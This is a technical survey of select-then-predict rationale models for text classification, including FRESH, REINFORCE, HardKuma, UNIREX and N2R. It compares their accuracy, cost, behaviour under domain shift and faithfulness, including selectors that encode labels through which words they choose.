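On film reviews, workers were right slightly more often with spans from FRESH than with spans from REINFORCE, but with 100 texts the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, as large as the difference itself. Random spans are also hard to beat here, because they contain about 218 words of a review, which is usually enough to reveal whether the critic liked the film. Scattered words are a more informative test. Workers' accuracy was only 0.65 with random words, compared with 0.87 for FRESH and 0.84 for REINFORCE, so both methods found words that carry sentiment.

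On MultiRC, neither method demonstrably helped people more than a random span did. FRESH scored four points above random and REINFORCE eight points below, and both differences could be chance. The 12-point gap between FRESH and REINFORCE is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence at best that FRESH is better. Workers reached 0.87 with the human annotations, so short passages that settle the question often exist. The models may have missed them because they had learned the task poorly. The classifier's macro-F1 was only 0.68 even with the full text, and attribution scores from a weak support model are an unreliable guide to the evidence.

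The clearest difference in readability favours REINFORCE. Workers rated its film spans 4.17 on average, compared with 3.88 for FRESH. The original tables give spreads of 0.59 and 0.57 for these ratings, with no label for the type of spread. Wiegreffe labels them standard errors, but they are too large for that. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of about 2 at most, so with 100 texts the standard error of an average cannot be much above 0.2. If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, and the gap of 0.29 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

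Readability is a poor guide to how useful a rationale is. On the film data, workers rated the REINFORCE spans easier to read than the human annotations, but they were right 88 per cent of the time with the spans and 99 per cent with the annotations. On MultiRC, workers were slightly more confident with REINFORCE spans than with FRESH spans, but they were wrong more often.

People strongly preferred unbroken text, as Jain and colleagues had expected. On MultiRC, FRESH's readability score rose from 2.50 for scattered words to 3.68 for a single span. With attention scores, using one span instead of scattered words lowered the predictor's macro-F1 by three points on AgNews and one on film reviews, made no difference on SST or MultiRC, and raised it by two points on Evidence Inference. A single span is therefore usually the better choice if people will read the rationales, since any loss in performance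 is often small.

### What each method costs

A single run of FRESH trains the support model and then the predictor, plus a third network if a tagger replaces the selection rule. A joint run trains two networks at the same time. The number of runs needed to find good settings makes a larger difference to the total compute.

| | FRESH | REINFORCE | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained per run | 2 or 3, in sequence | 2, together | 2, together |
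| Main choices | Attribution score and selection rule | Length and contiguity weights | Target rate and contiguity weight |
| Hyperparameter trials in the comparison | None | 20 | None |
| Control of length | Exact for every text | Indirect, through a penalty | Target for the average text |
| Largest gap between seeds (macro-F1 points) | 14 | 37 | 60 |

A user who runs 20 trials trains 20 selectors and 20 predictors for one dataset. Testing all four variants of FRESH requires training one support model and four predictors. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that training separate networks uses extra energy, but argue that the hyperparameter search usually uses the most energy in developing a model.

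The difference grows when the required rationale length changes. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiments with rationales half as long and had to search for new REINFORCE settings. For FRESH, the support model and its attribution scores stay the same, so only the predictor needs retraining. HardKuma's multiplier is meant to make a new length easy to set, but the joint model still needs retraining from scratch.

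FRESH adds no penalty weights, but it still needs some tuning. The attribution score has to be chosen, and a poor choice can hurt results, as Chrysostomou and Aletras found on IMDB. Each score needs its own predictor, so trying five scores takes six training runs, counting the support model. That is still well below 20 joint runs, and each run trains an ordinary supervised classifier, which is easier to train reliably than two networks that depend on each other.

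Joint training takes more work in practice because its results vary with the random seed. If one run in five fails, a user has to train several models and check each one before trusting any of them. The same applies to FRESH on Evidence Inference, though its worst run there was still better than the best REINFORCE run.

After training, the three methods need similar amounts of computation. The shorter text makes the predictor faster, but all three methods still have to process the whole document once to find the rationale. FRESH also needs a backward pass if its scores are gradients.

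Jain and colleagues suggest that FRESH could reduce how much people have to read when they classify documents themselves. Someone sorting film reviews would read about 218 words of each instead of 728. At the error rates in the user study, that reader would mislabel about one review in twelve. On MultiRC, the reader would be wrong for nearly one passage in three, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

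## Do the comparisons hold in new domains and with later language models?

The 2020 comparison by Jain and colleagues tested every model on text from the same source as its training data, and used only BERT and closely related networks. Later studies changed these conditions, but usually for only one of the three methods at a time. FRESH lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar reviews than a full-text model, unless its support model had received extra training.

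### FRESH on unfamiliar reviews

Li and colleagues trained FRESH on one collection of reviews and tested it on others without retraining, using a setup from Chrysostomou and Aletras. In a new domain, FRESH's support model may give high scores to the wrong words, and its predictor may receive words whose meaning it never learned.

The table gives macro-F1 averaged over five seeds. The last two columns use a support model that Li and colleagues trained to resist small changes to its input.

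| Trained on, tested on | Full text | Scaled attention | DeepLift | Scaled attention, robust support model | DeepLift, robust support model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 | 86.3 | 81.1 |
| SST, Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 80.4 |
| IMDB, SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 80.6 | 72.9 |
| IMDB, Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Yelp, SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 69.9 |
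| Yelp, IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 66.6 | 86.7 | 79.1 |

In new domains, FRESH with an ordinary support model scored on average 8 points below the full-text model when it used scaled attention and 17 points below when it used DeepLift. On test data from the training domains, the gaps were only about 3 and 4 points. The two attribution scores would therefore have looked almost equally good on development data from the training domain, so anyone using FRESH on a new kind of text needs some labelled examples of that text to choose between them.

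The worst result with scaled attention, 59.3, came from training on Yelp and testing on SST. The selection rate seems to follow the training data. If so, a model trained to keep 10 per cent of a Yelp review would keep only about two words of a typical SST sentence. But the robust support model reached 82.0 on the same test, so the ordinary model must also have chosen poor words. The loss was much smaller when moving between three kinds of Amazon product reviews, where scaled attention scored 0.7 to 5.5 points below the full text.

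The robust support model brought the average for scaled attention to 86.0, close to the full-text average of 87.4. On SST, most of the benefit came from training the model to resist small changes. Without that part of the training, sufficiency for DeepLift fell from 0.71 to 0.42, while removing the part that guides the model's attention lowered it only to 0.64. The robust model's scores also depended less on its random initial parameters. Li and colleagues compared the top quarter of words from models that differed only in those parameters. The overlap, measured as the number of words both models picked divided by the number either picked, was 0.33 to 0.44 for ordinary models and 0.41 to 0.56 for robust ones.

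FRESH got its best result on text from its training domain. On Yelp, using DeepLift scores from the robust support model, it reached 97.1 with 10 per cent of the words, compared with 96.9 for an ordinary full-text model. This 0.2-point lead is too small to show that discarding text helps, and it depends on both the attribution score and the support model. DeepLift gave 93.6 with the ordinary support model. With the robust one, attention gave 87.1 and integrated gradients 71.2. The last figure is doubtful because the published results for integrated gradients and gradient times input are identical in every row for the robust model. Li and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or HardKuma, so their results do not show how well jointly trained selectors handle a new domain.

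### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

FRESH needs rationales from which a new model can learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency identifies such rationales. As rationales they used words that people had marked, some of them for other tasks, and they tested four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters. For each text, they subtracted the probability of the correct label given the rationale alone from its probability given the full text. A difference of zero means the rationale is sufficient.

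They then trained the models on full texts with an extra loss that pushed the attention weights towards the marked words. Across 14 versions of six datasets, this raised the average F1 in six cases each for BERT and GPT-Neo, seven for Pythia and eight for ModernBERT. Most of BERT's gains were consistent across repeated runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were.

The marked words gave the clearest benefit on new topics, in a task where models had to recognise sentences that make an argument about an issue such as the minimum wage. They raised BERT's F1 by 14 per cent on new topics and by 1 per cent on familiar ones, probably because BERT relied less on vocabulary specific to the training topics. The other three models did not benefit on new topics, so the improvement is not a general property of rationales.

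Sufficiency did not predict which rationales would help. BERT tended to gain more on datasets with more sufficient rationales, but the correlation (−0.49) was based on only six data points and was not significant. On individual texts, BERT and GPT-Neo tended to be more accurate when the rationale was less sufficient. Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 from the full text, the difference between that and its probability from the rationale alone cannot exceed 0.3, so very large differences occur only where the full-text prediction is right. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly reflects the influence of the surrounding words, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

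Chrysostomou and Aletras had similarly found that sufficiency did not reliably indicate how accurate FRESH predictors were. However, Kamp and colleagues' models still received the full text, and people had chosen the rationales, so a predictor trained only on machine-selected words could behave differently.

### UNIREX changes the predictor to fit the rationale

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, drop the rule that the predictor reads only the selected words. Their predictor reads the full text, while a selector scores every word and the program keeps the top k per cent. During training, the program also runs the predictor on the rationale alone and on the text without the rationale. If L_full, L_rationale and L_rest are the prediction losses on these three inputs, the two losses for faithfulness are

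comprehensiveness loss = max(−m₁, L_full − L_rest) + m₁

sufficiency loss = max(−m₂, L_rationale − L_full) + m₂

The margins m₁ and m₂ stop training from pushing the differences further once they are large enough. Suppose m₁ is 1, the full text has a loss of 0.2, and the text without the rationale has a loss of 0.5. The comprehensiveness loss is then 0.7, and it reaches zero when removing the rationale raises the prediction loss to 1.2. Another loss trains for plausibility by comparing the selector's scores with words that people have marked. The full objective is a weighted sum of these losses and the ordinary classification loss.

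Keeping the top k per cent of words blocks gradients, just as drawing a zero or one does. UNIREX doesn't remove this block, so the faithfulness losses update the predictor and the human annotations update the selector. Training therefore makes the predictor depend on the selected words, whereas the other methods search for words that already allow a good prediction. In one version the two models share an encoder, so all the losses affect the shared layers.

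An experiment on SST suggests that a predictor can learn to depend on words that people consider unimportant. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the rationales were the words that people had marked, and 0.242 when they were what appear to be the unmarked words. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, was worse for the unmarked words, at 0.357 against 0.249.

Chan and colleagues compared UNIREX with FRESH, A2R and several full-text methods on five datasets. Every method used BigBird, a relative of BERT that can read up to 4,096 tokens. They rescaled each measure so that the worst method scored 0 and the best 1, then averaged the scores for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. Without human annotations, the best version of UNIREX scored 9.2 per cent higher than the best of the other methods, a full-text method called SGT. With annotations, two versions of UNIREX scored over 30 per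 cent higher than A2R, which was also trained on them. FRESH and A2R did well on faithfulness but poorly on task performance.

These percentages are hard to interpret. If all the methods have accuracies between 93 and 94 per cent, rescaling stretches that one-point range to run from 0 to 1. UNIREX also trains directly on the two measures used to judge its faithfulness. The FRESH baseline took its scores from integrated gradients, which was one of the weakest choices for FRESH in Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests. It also calculated them with three steps instead of the usual 50. The comparison included neither REINFORCE nor HardKuma. It supports the expectation that a predictor with access to the full text keeps more of its accuracy, but such a predictor can also use words outside the rationale.

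### Teaching a smaller model which words to select

Joint training is harder when the networks are small, because a weak predictor gives the selector poor feedback. Dai and Goebel address this in *Learn from A Rationalist* with a method called REKD. They first train a select-then-predict model built on a large network, the teacher. A smaller student then learns from the labels, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's choice of words. Its loss is

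α · L_own + (1 − α) · (λ · D_words + τ² · D_label)

L_own is the student's ordinary joint training loss, including a penalty for missing the target selection rate. D_words sums the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's selection probabilities for each word, and D_label does the same for the predicted labels. If the teacher selects a word with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.6, that word adds 0.23 to D_words.

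The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. Without the random noise, a word with a moderately positive teacher logit of 2 has a selection value of 0.60 at the start and almost exactly 1 at the end. The student therefore learns to match soft selection values first and nearly binary ones later. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller label gradients at high temperatures.

On IMDB reviews truncated to 256 tokens, all the rationale models kept about 10 per cent of the text. The table gives average accuracy over ten seeds.

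| Accuracy (%) | Full text | Joint training alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | not applicable |
| BERT-small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT-mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |

Both students did better with a tenth of the text than the same networks did with all of it. But the full-text networks had no teacher, so the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's predictions rather than from its rationales. The gain was larger on images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the smallest student's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 93.6 per cent when it used about 15 per cent of each image. Students that only imitated the teacher, without joint training, generally did worse.

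The result for BERT-base complicates the 2020 comparison, in which REINFORCE lost eight points on film reviews and varied widely between seeds. Here joint training lost only 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Dai and Goebel used straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 20,000 training reviews, whereas the earlier film dataset had fewer than 2,000 texts in total. They also replaced unselected words with zero vectors, which Jain and colleagues had suspected might harm BERT. Joint training can therefore be stable with BERT even when zero vectors are used, at least on a sentiment task with plenty of data.

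Dai and Goebel judge rationales only by accuracy at a given length. They argue that a model may rely on something people consider irrelevant, such as the name of a hospital in a radiology report, and that a rationale should reveal this. However, if the teacher's selector signals the label with a code, a student could learn that code without losing accuracy.

### Selecting the words to which the predictor responds

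The usual objective, maximum mutual information (MMI), rewards the selector when the predictor gets the label right. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind DAR, argues that this reward diminishes too early. If a reviewer writes that the food is delicious and then "I like it very much", either remark reveals the opinion, so adding the second barely lowers the loss.

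To test this, Liu and colleagues took the words that people had marked as relevant to a beer's aroma, replaced a varying share of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60 per cent of the words were marked ones, each additional marked word reduced the loss by less.

Their method, N2R (norm to rationale), keeps the usual loss for the predictor but gives the selector a different one:

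selector loss = −log ‖Enc(Z)‖

Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected words Z, and ‖Enc(Z)‖ is its length, or norm. Training alternates between updating the predictor and updating the selector, with the other held fixed.

Liu and colleagues reason that a trained network responds strongly to features it has learned and weakly to others. They illustrate this with a single layer whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) produces the vector (1, 1, 1), of length 1.73, and the input (0, 0, 0, 1) produces a vector of zeros. In the test with replaced words, the vector's length grew faster as the share of genuine words increased.

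Their mathematical argument assumes that all useful features contribute equally and that noise contributes nothing, which they acknowledge may not be true. The vector's length also does not depend on the correct label, so words whose spurious correlations the predictor has learned could produce long vectors.

The next table gives F1 scores for agreement with human annotations, using small recurrent networks that kept about 15 per cent of the words.

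| F1 score | Joint training alone | A2I | N2R | N2R with the usual loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

N2R's gains are clear for beer appearance and hotel cleanliness. For aroma, its lead over A2I is smaller than the variation between A2I's own runs. Liu and colleagues report a relative gain of 5.1 per cent over A2I on hotel service, but they calculate it from the combined version's score, and N2R alone gains 3.2 per cent. VER, which keeps the usual objective and varies the predictor's training input, scored within two points of N2R on all four datasets. A method can therefore get most of this improvement without replacing the objective.

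The combined version did best on every dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that the usual loss gives the selector more guidance early on, when few of the words it selects are relevant, and the vector's length gives more guidance later.

With BERT and about 10 per cent of the words selected, N2R scored 49.9 for appearance and 57.6 for aroma. The best competing method scored 39.0 and 49.1, but Liu and colleagues took those results from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

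### Rationales picked by Llama

No study appears to have directly tested REINFORCE, HardKuma and FRESH together on a current large language model. The closest evidence is a comparison between N2R and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards. Liu and colleagues had Llama output a label followed by words copied from the review, so it was selecting evidence rather than writing a free-text explanation.

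They tried fine-tuning Llama on the labels, and prompting it with two example reviews and their rationales.

| | N2R: F1 | Fine-tuned Llama: F1 | Prompted Llama: F1 | N2R: precision | Fine-tuned Llama: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 72.7 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 81.9 | 86.3 |
| Beer aroma | 68.7 | 59.8 | 20.6 | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Hotel service | 48.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 77.3 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.8 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 31.8 | 54.9 |

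N2R had the higher F1 on both beer datasets, and the better version of Llama had the higher F1 on both hotel datasets. However, the selections differed in length, because Liu and colleagues did not limit Llama's, reasoning that language models count poorly. Judging from precision and recall, the fine-tuned Llama kept roughly 10 per cent of the words in beer reviews and 5 or 6 per cent in hotel reviews, while N2R kept about 15 per cent in both. Annotators marked only 8.9 per cent of the words for hotel cleanliness, so a selector that keeps 15 per cent can reach at most about 60 per cent precision there. A comparison at equal lengths could therefore give a different result.

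The prompted model did no better than chance on beer appearance. Its precision was 15.4 per cent, whereas randomly chosen words would score about 18.5 per cent. In one published example, the words it selected to support the appearance label praised the beer's balance of styles and its aftertaste. It may have evaluated the whole review instead of the requested aspect, and a clearer prompt might correct this.

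Even if Llama selected words accurately, they would not be a rationale in the select-then-predict sense. Llama reads the entire review and writes the label before it copies any words, so nothing makes the label depend on those words. The F1 scores measure only agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. Kamp and colleagues cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), who found that attribution scores reflected the behaviour of large language models better than the models' prompted explanations did, and agreed better with human rationales. Attribution scores are therefore a plausible starting point for applying FRESH to larger models.

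## Does the selected text explain the prediction?

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected words, so an unselected word can influence the prediction only by affecting which words are selected. Suppose a beer review mentions a ruby colour and a caramel aroma, and the selector keeps only the words about colour. Changing "caramel" to "smoke" can change the prediction only if it changes which words the selector keeps.

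The guarantee holds only if every mask value is exactly zero or one, since fractional values carry extra information. The predictor must also take the words themselves as input. Jain and colleagues point out that BERT's vector for one word can contain information from every other word in the text. A predictor that reused the support model's vectors for the selected words would therefore receive information from the rest of the review. The FRESH predictor avoids this by computing new vectors from the shortened text.

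### Whose prediction does FRESH explain?

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the attribution scores. Suppose the support model gives a beer a low rating because of the word "skunky", but its attention weights are highest on "pours" and "bottle", and so misdescribe the model. FRESH passes "pours" and "bottle" to the new predictor, which will probably predict badly, but the rationale still contains everything that this predictor received. Jain and colleagues therefore allow any scoring method and claim faithfulness only with respect to the new predictor.

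FRESH therefore does not explain the support model. The two models can label the same review differently, and when they agree, it may be for different reasons. Someone who wants to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use would have to replace it with the FRESH predictor and accept any loss of accuracy.

Even for the new predictor, the rationale shows only which words it could have used. A film review rationale in the 2020 comparison had about 218 words, and the predictor may have ignored most of them.

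### A label carried by "the" and "a"

The main objection to calling such a rationale an explanation is that the selector has read the whole text, so it can work out the label and pass it on through its choice of words. Suppose every review contains both "the" and "a", and the selector may keep one word. It keeps "the" if the review seems positive and "a" if it seems negative. The predictor learns that "the" means positive, and the guarantee still holds because the predictor received only that one word. But if someone changes "gorgeous" to "murky", the selector switches from "the" to "a" and the prediction flips, although neither adjective was in the rationale.

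Joint training can favour this code over selecting an opinion word, because the code can match the accuracy of the full text and a single opinion word seldom does. Both masks keep one word, so the length penalty is the same and the code has the lower total loss.

The code can also start from a small chance difference. If the selector happens to keep "the" in 55 per cent of positive reviews and 45 per cent of negative ones, the best prediction is 0.55 for "the" and 0.45 for "a". In a positive review, keeping "the" gives a squared error of 0.20, while keeping "a" gives 0.30. So the selector learns to keep "the" more often in positive reviews, and the predictor becomes more confident.

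Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this behaviour through conditional dependence. Applied to a mask, their definition means that the choice of words still helps to predict the label once the words themselves are known. For example, the selector's choice of "the" reveals almost everything about a review's rating, even though the word's presence in the review reveals nothing about it.

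### Selectors that learned a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can reward extreme forms of such codes. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature. The selector classifies the input and marks a different position for each class. They extended the argument to uncertain labels, because a long input has enough possible masks to represent many levels of confidence. A mask that keeps 19 of 145 words can take about 2.8 × 10²³ forms, enough to encode about 78 bits, whereas a yes-or-no label needs only one bit.

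They then tested selectors on images of handwritten digits. To detect a code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5. These masks don't depend on the digit, so the evaluator can learn only from the pixel values. L2X trains its selector with re-parameterised gradients, and INVASE uses REINFORCE. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks. BASE-X is a jointly trained control that uses the same gradient method as REAL-X.

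| Accuracy on digits (%) | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X identified the digit from a single pixel out of 784 with 96 per cent accuracy. EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits from the same pixel, so nearly all the information must have been in the pixel's location. The drop for INVASE probably has a different cause. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 images by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

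Training a new predictor on the selected features, a common way to check explanations, would not reveal the code, because the new predictor would learn it. The check for interlocking, which trains a fresh predictor on each of two selections, has the same limitation. It can show which selection carries more information about the label, but not whether that information comes from the words themselves or from the choice of which words to select.

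Jethani and colleagues also found that joint selectors leave out features that only determine which other features matter. In each of three synthetic datasets, one feature determined which formula produced the label. REAL-X always selected that feature, while the joint methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. A selector can similarly use the headings in beer reviews to choose a rationale that leaves them out.

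### A claim that the predictor never read

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, obtained a similar result with text instead of images of digits. The task in the FEVER dataset is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim. Nobody can do this reliably without the claim, and a BERT model trained on the documents alone reached a test accuracy of 0.56, compared with 0.92 for one given both.

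Holvoet trained a select-then-predict model with an extra penalty for keeping any word of the claim. The best models kept none of the claim and still reached 0.80 with 10 per cent of the input and 0.78 with 20 per cent. Their predictors could only have received information about the claim through the choice of document words. For the claim that the composer Harris Jayaraj is Indian, one of these models kept his name, "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. A selector that keeps matching words when a claim is true, and other words when it is false, would let the predictor distinguish true claims from false ones without seeing them.

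The penalty forced the models to leave out the claim, but some ordinary runs without it kept only 2 to 4 per cent of the claim's words and had test accuracies of 0.75 to 0.77. This is more worrying, because it suggests that an unlucky starting point is enough to produce a code. The evidence on MultiRC is weaker, because models that kept no words from the question or answer reached 0.60 and 0.64, while always guessing the more common label would give about 0.57.

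The thesis defines a model's degree of unfaithfulness as

u = accuracy of its own predictor − accuracy of an outside predictor on the same rationales

The outside predictor is a BERT model trained on full inputs, so it could not have learned a code. To lower u, Holvoet adds a loss that penalises the squared difference between the two predictors' outputs. DAR uses a frozen full-text classifier in a similar way. The table shows the runs with the best validation accuracy at a selection rate of 10 per cent.

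| Training | Claim words kept (%) | Own predictor | Outside predictor | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Penalty on claim words | 0 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Unfaithfulness loss | 80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

In this table the ordinary run has a lower u than the run with the unfaithfulness loss, but averaged over all runs the loss reduced u from 0.21 to 0.08, and from 0.11 to 0.03 at a selection rate of 20 per cent. The loss seems to prevent bad runs more than it improves good ones. Part of the reduction follows from the loss itself, which trains the model to agree with the kind of outside predictor that u relies on. A high u also does not prove there is a code, since a model trained on full inputs may handle fragments badly.

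### What is left of the problem in FRESH

FRESH removes the incentive for the support model to encode the label in its choice of words. The new predictor's errors are not used to train the support model, so nothing in training rewards it for giving high scores to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones.

The selected text can still give the label away, because the scores come from a model that has read the whole input and made its own prediction. If that model's attention happened to fall on a comma in positive reviews and on a full stop in negative ones, the new predictor would learn that pattern. Users can also reintroduce a weak incentive to give the label away if they try several types of score and keep the one whose predictor does best on development data, since scores that reveal the label will tend to do well.

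Scores computed for a particular class create a more specific leak. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) illustrate it with a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Suppose the full note implies a 55 per cent chance of readmission. A score for the class "readmitted" ranks "denies" low because the word counts against that class. Without that word, the shortened note appears to report chest pain, and the chance seems to be 80 per cent. Jethani et al. prove that scores computed for the true label can make the selected features predict better than the full input. Scores computed for the predicted label cannot do this on average, though they can still exaggerate the predicted class in individual cases.

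A FRESH user who scores words by gradients should therefore compute them for the predicted class in training as well as at test time, when the true label is unknown. Pooling each gradient by a dot product with the word vector gives a signed score, so the user can drop evidence against the predicted class. The length of the gradient has no sign, and it is the same for both classes when there are only two and their probabilities add up to 1. Attention weights do not depend on a chosen class.

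Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, measured how much the masks reveal about each model's decision by training a separate network to predict it from the list of zeros and ones, without any words.

| Accuracy from the mask alone (%) | SST | AgNews | IMDB | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
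| REINFORCE | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | not reported | not reported |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 |

On the first three datasets, the masks from FRESH reveal less than those from joint training, as one would expect without the incentive. FRESH's higher figure on Evidence Inference may mean little, because the most common label covers 39 per cent of that test set. A mask also has one entry per word, so differences in text length between topics could explain part of the AgNews result.

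Their other test has a better baseline, the full text. They predicted the decision from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words, first in the full text and then in the rationale. On IMDB, accuracy was 51.2 per cent with counts from the full text, 52.5 with counts from FRESH rationales and 57.8 with counts from REINFORCE rationales. On AgNews the figures were 41.4, 43.3 and 46.8, and HardKuma reached 47.7. Selection therefore made these trivial features more informative, though only slightly in FRESH. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the mask test does not prove that the predictors use such signals. The FRESH predictor receives only the selected words, not the mask.

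### What readers take a highlight to mean

A rationale can mislead even when the selector doesn't encode the label in punctuation or position. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and keeps "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a reader of the rationale would conclude that the model had given too much weight to one critical word. Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector that determines the label in this way a dominant selector.

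"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" argues that readers take highlighted text in one of two ways. Some take it as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it. Others take it as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. Its selector may have settled on the label before choosing the words, in which case the highlight is not a neutral summary. Reading the highlight as evidence also conflicts with the model's design, in which the words are chosen before the label is predicted.

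The difference matters when someone wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a mixed review of a book holder, from which one model keeps only the word "nice" and another keeps a range of remarks for and against the product. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, the word "nice" is not enough to show whether the customer is right. The architecture does not guarantee that the longer selection is a better basis for an answer, although it looks like one.

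They think more plausible rationales would not solve this, because a selector trained to choose words that people find convincing would also have chosen "disappointed". By the same reasoning, Jain and colleagues' user study shows that people can often infer the label from a rationale, but it does not show that the model reached the label in the same way.

### Can people predict what the selector will keep?

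Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. In their example, an ordinary classifier first reads the whole text. A selector then keeps the first word if this classifier predicts positive and the first two words if it predicts negative, and a second classifier learns to predict the label from the number of words kept. The rationale is as opaque as the first classifier. The problem is hidden if the selector instead keeps the three most positive words for a positive prediction and the three most negative words for a negative one. Readers would find these rationales sensible, although the same opaque model still makes the decision.

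A complement predictor like 3PLAYER's would not prevent this, because the selector could keep all the relevant words, as the complement predictor requires, and still include the one- or two-word signal.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether real selectors behave in ways that people can follow. They trained a HardKuma and a REINFORCE model on the five-class version of SST and replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human judges checked 100 replacements and found that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91. The table covers only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged.

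| | HardKuma | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the rationale (%) | 33.5 | 22.6 |
| Selection changes at the replaced word itself (%) | 29.6 | 78.3 |

With HardKuma, about 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. The changes were spread over most sentences, so they did not come from just a few odd ones. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of the model's behaviour and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right; guessing would give about 40.

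This instability is not evidence of a hidden code, because when two words support the label equally well, a tiny change can change which one the selector picks. The study does show that readers could not anticipate the selector's choices, even for small edits. It did not include FRESH, whose top-k rule is easy to state but whose scores come from a network as opaque as these selectors.

### Ways to narrow the gap

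Restricting the selector would address the cause of the problem. Holvoet suggests but did not test a simpler selector, such as an LSTM, that may be too weak to make the prediction itself. This is unlikely to be enough for sentiment, because an LSTM predicted beer ratings from the full text nearly as well as the best network of Lei and colleagues. Limiting the selector's input is a stronger restriction. If the selector processed each sentence separately, its choice in the first sentence could not depend on the verdict in the last. But it could no longer skip a remark that repeats an earlier one, or use a heading in one sentence to interpret the next.

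Jacovi and Goldberg note that a selector with no access to the task could produce a true summary, but they knew of no model with such a selector. It would have trouble identifying which aspect of a beer matters.

Training the predictor on random masks, as in REAL-X, prevents it from learning a code. This reduced accuracy only slightly on digits, but random masks worked poorly when Liu, Deng and colleagues tried them on beer reviews. REAL-X's masks would also be too long for these reviews. Keeping each word with probability 0.5 leaves about 72 words of a 145-word review, so the predictor would practically never train on a 19-word rationale.

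Jacovi and Goldberg propose to reverse the order instead. In their predict-select-verify scheme, a model first predicts the label from the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same model predicts the same label, and a final step confirms that it does. Because the model predicts before the selector runs, selection cannot lower accuracy or influence the decision. The selected words are evidence in the sense that they alone lead the model to the same label, but the model may have relied on other words when it made the decision. Zheng and colleagues also object that the model gives arbitrary answers on partly masked text. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this risk by including randomly masked texts in training.

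The remaining reply is to keep the design and claim less for it. Jain and colleagues do this in their conclusion. They write that FRESH guarantees that a known part of the document informed the classification, but that it is not easy to tell why FRESH selected that part, and that it is also unclear how the predictor uses the rationale.

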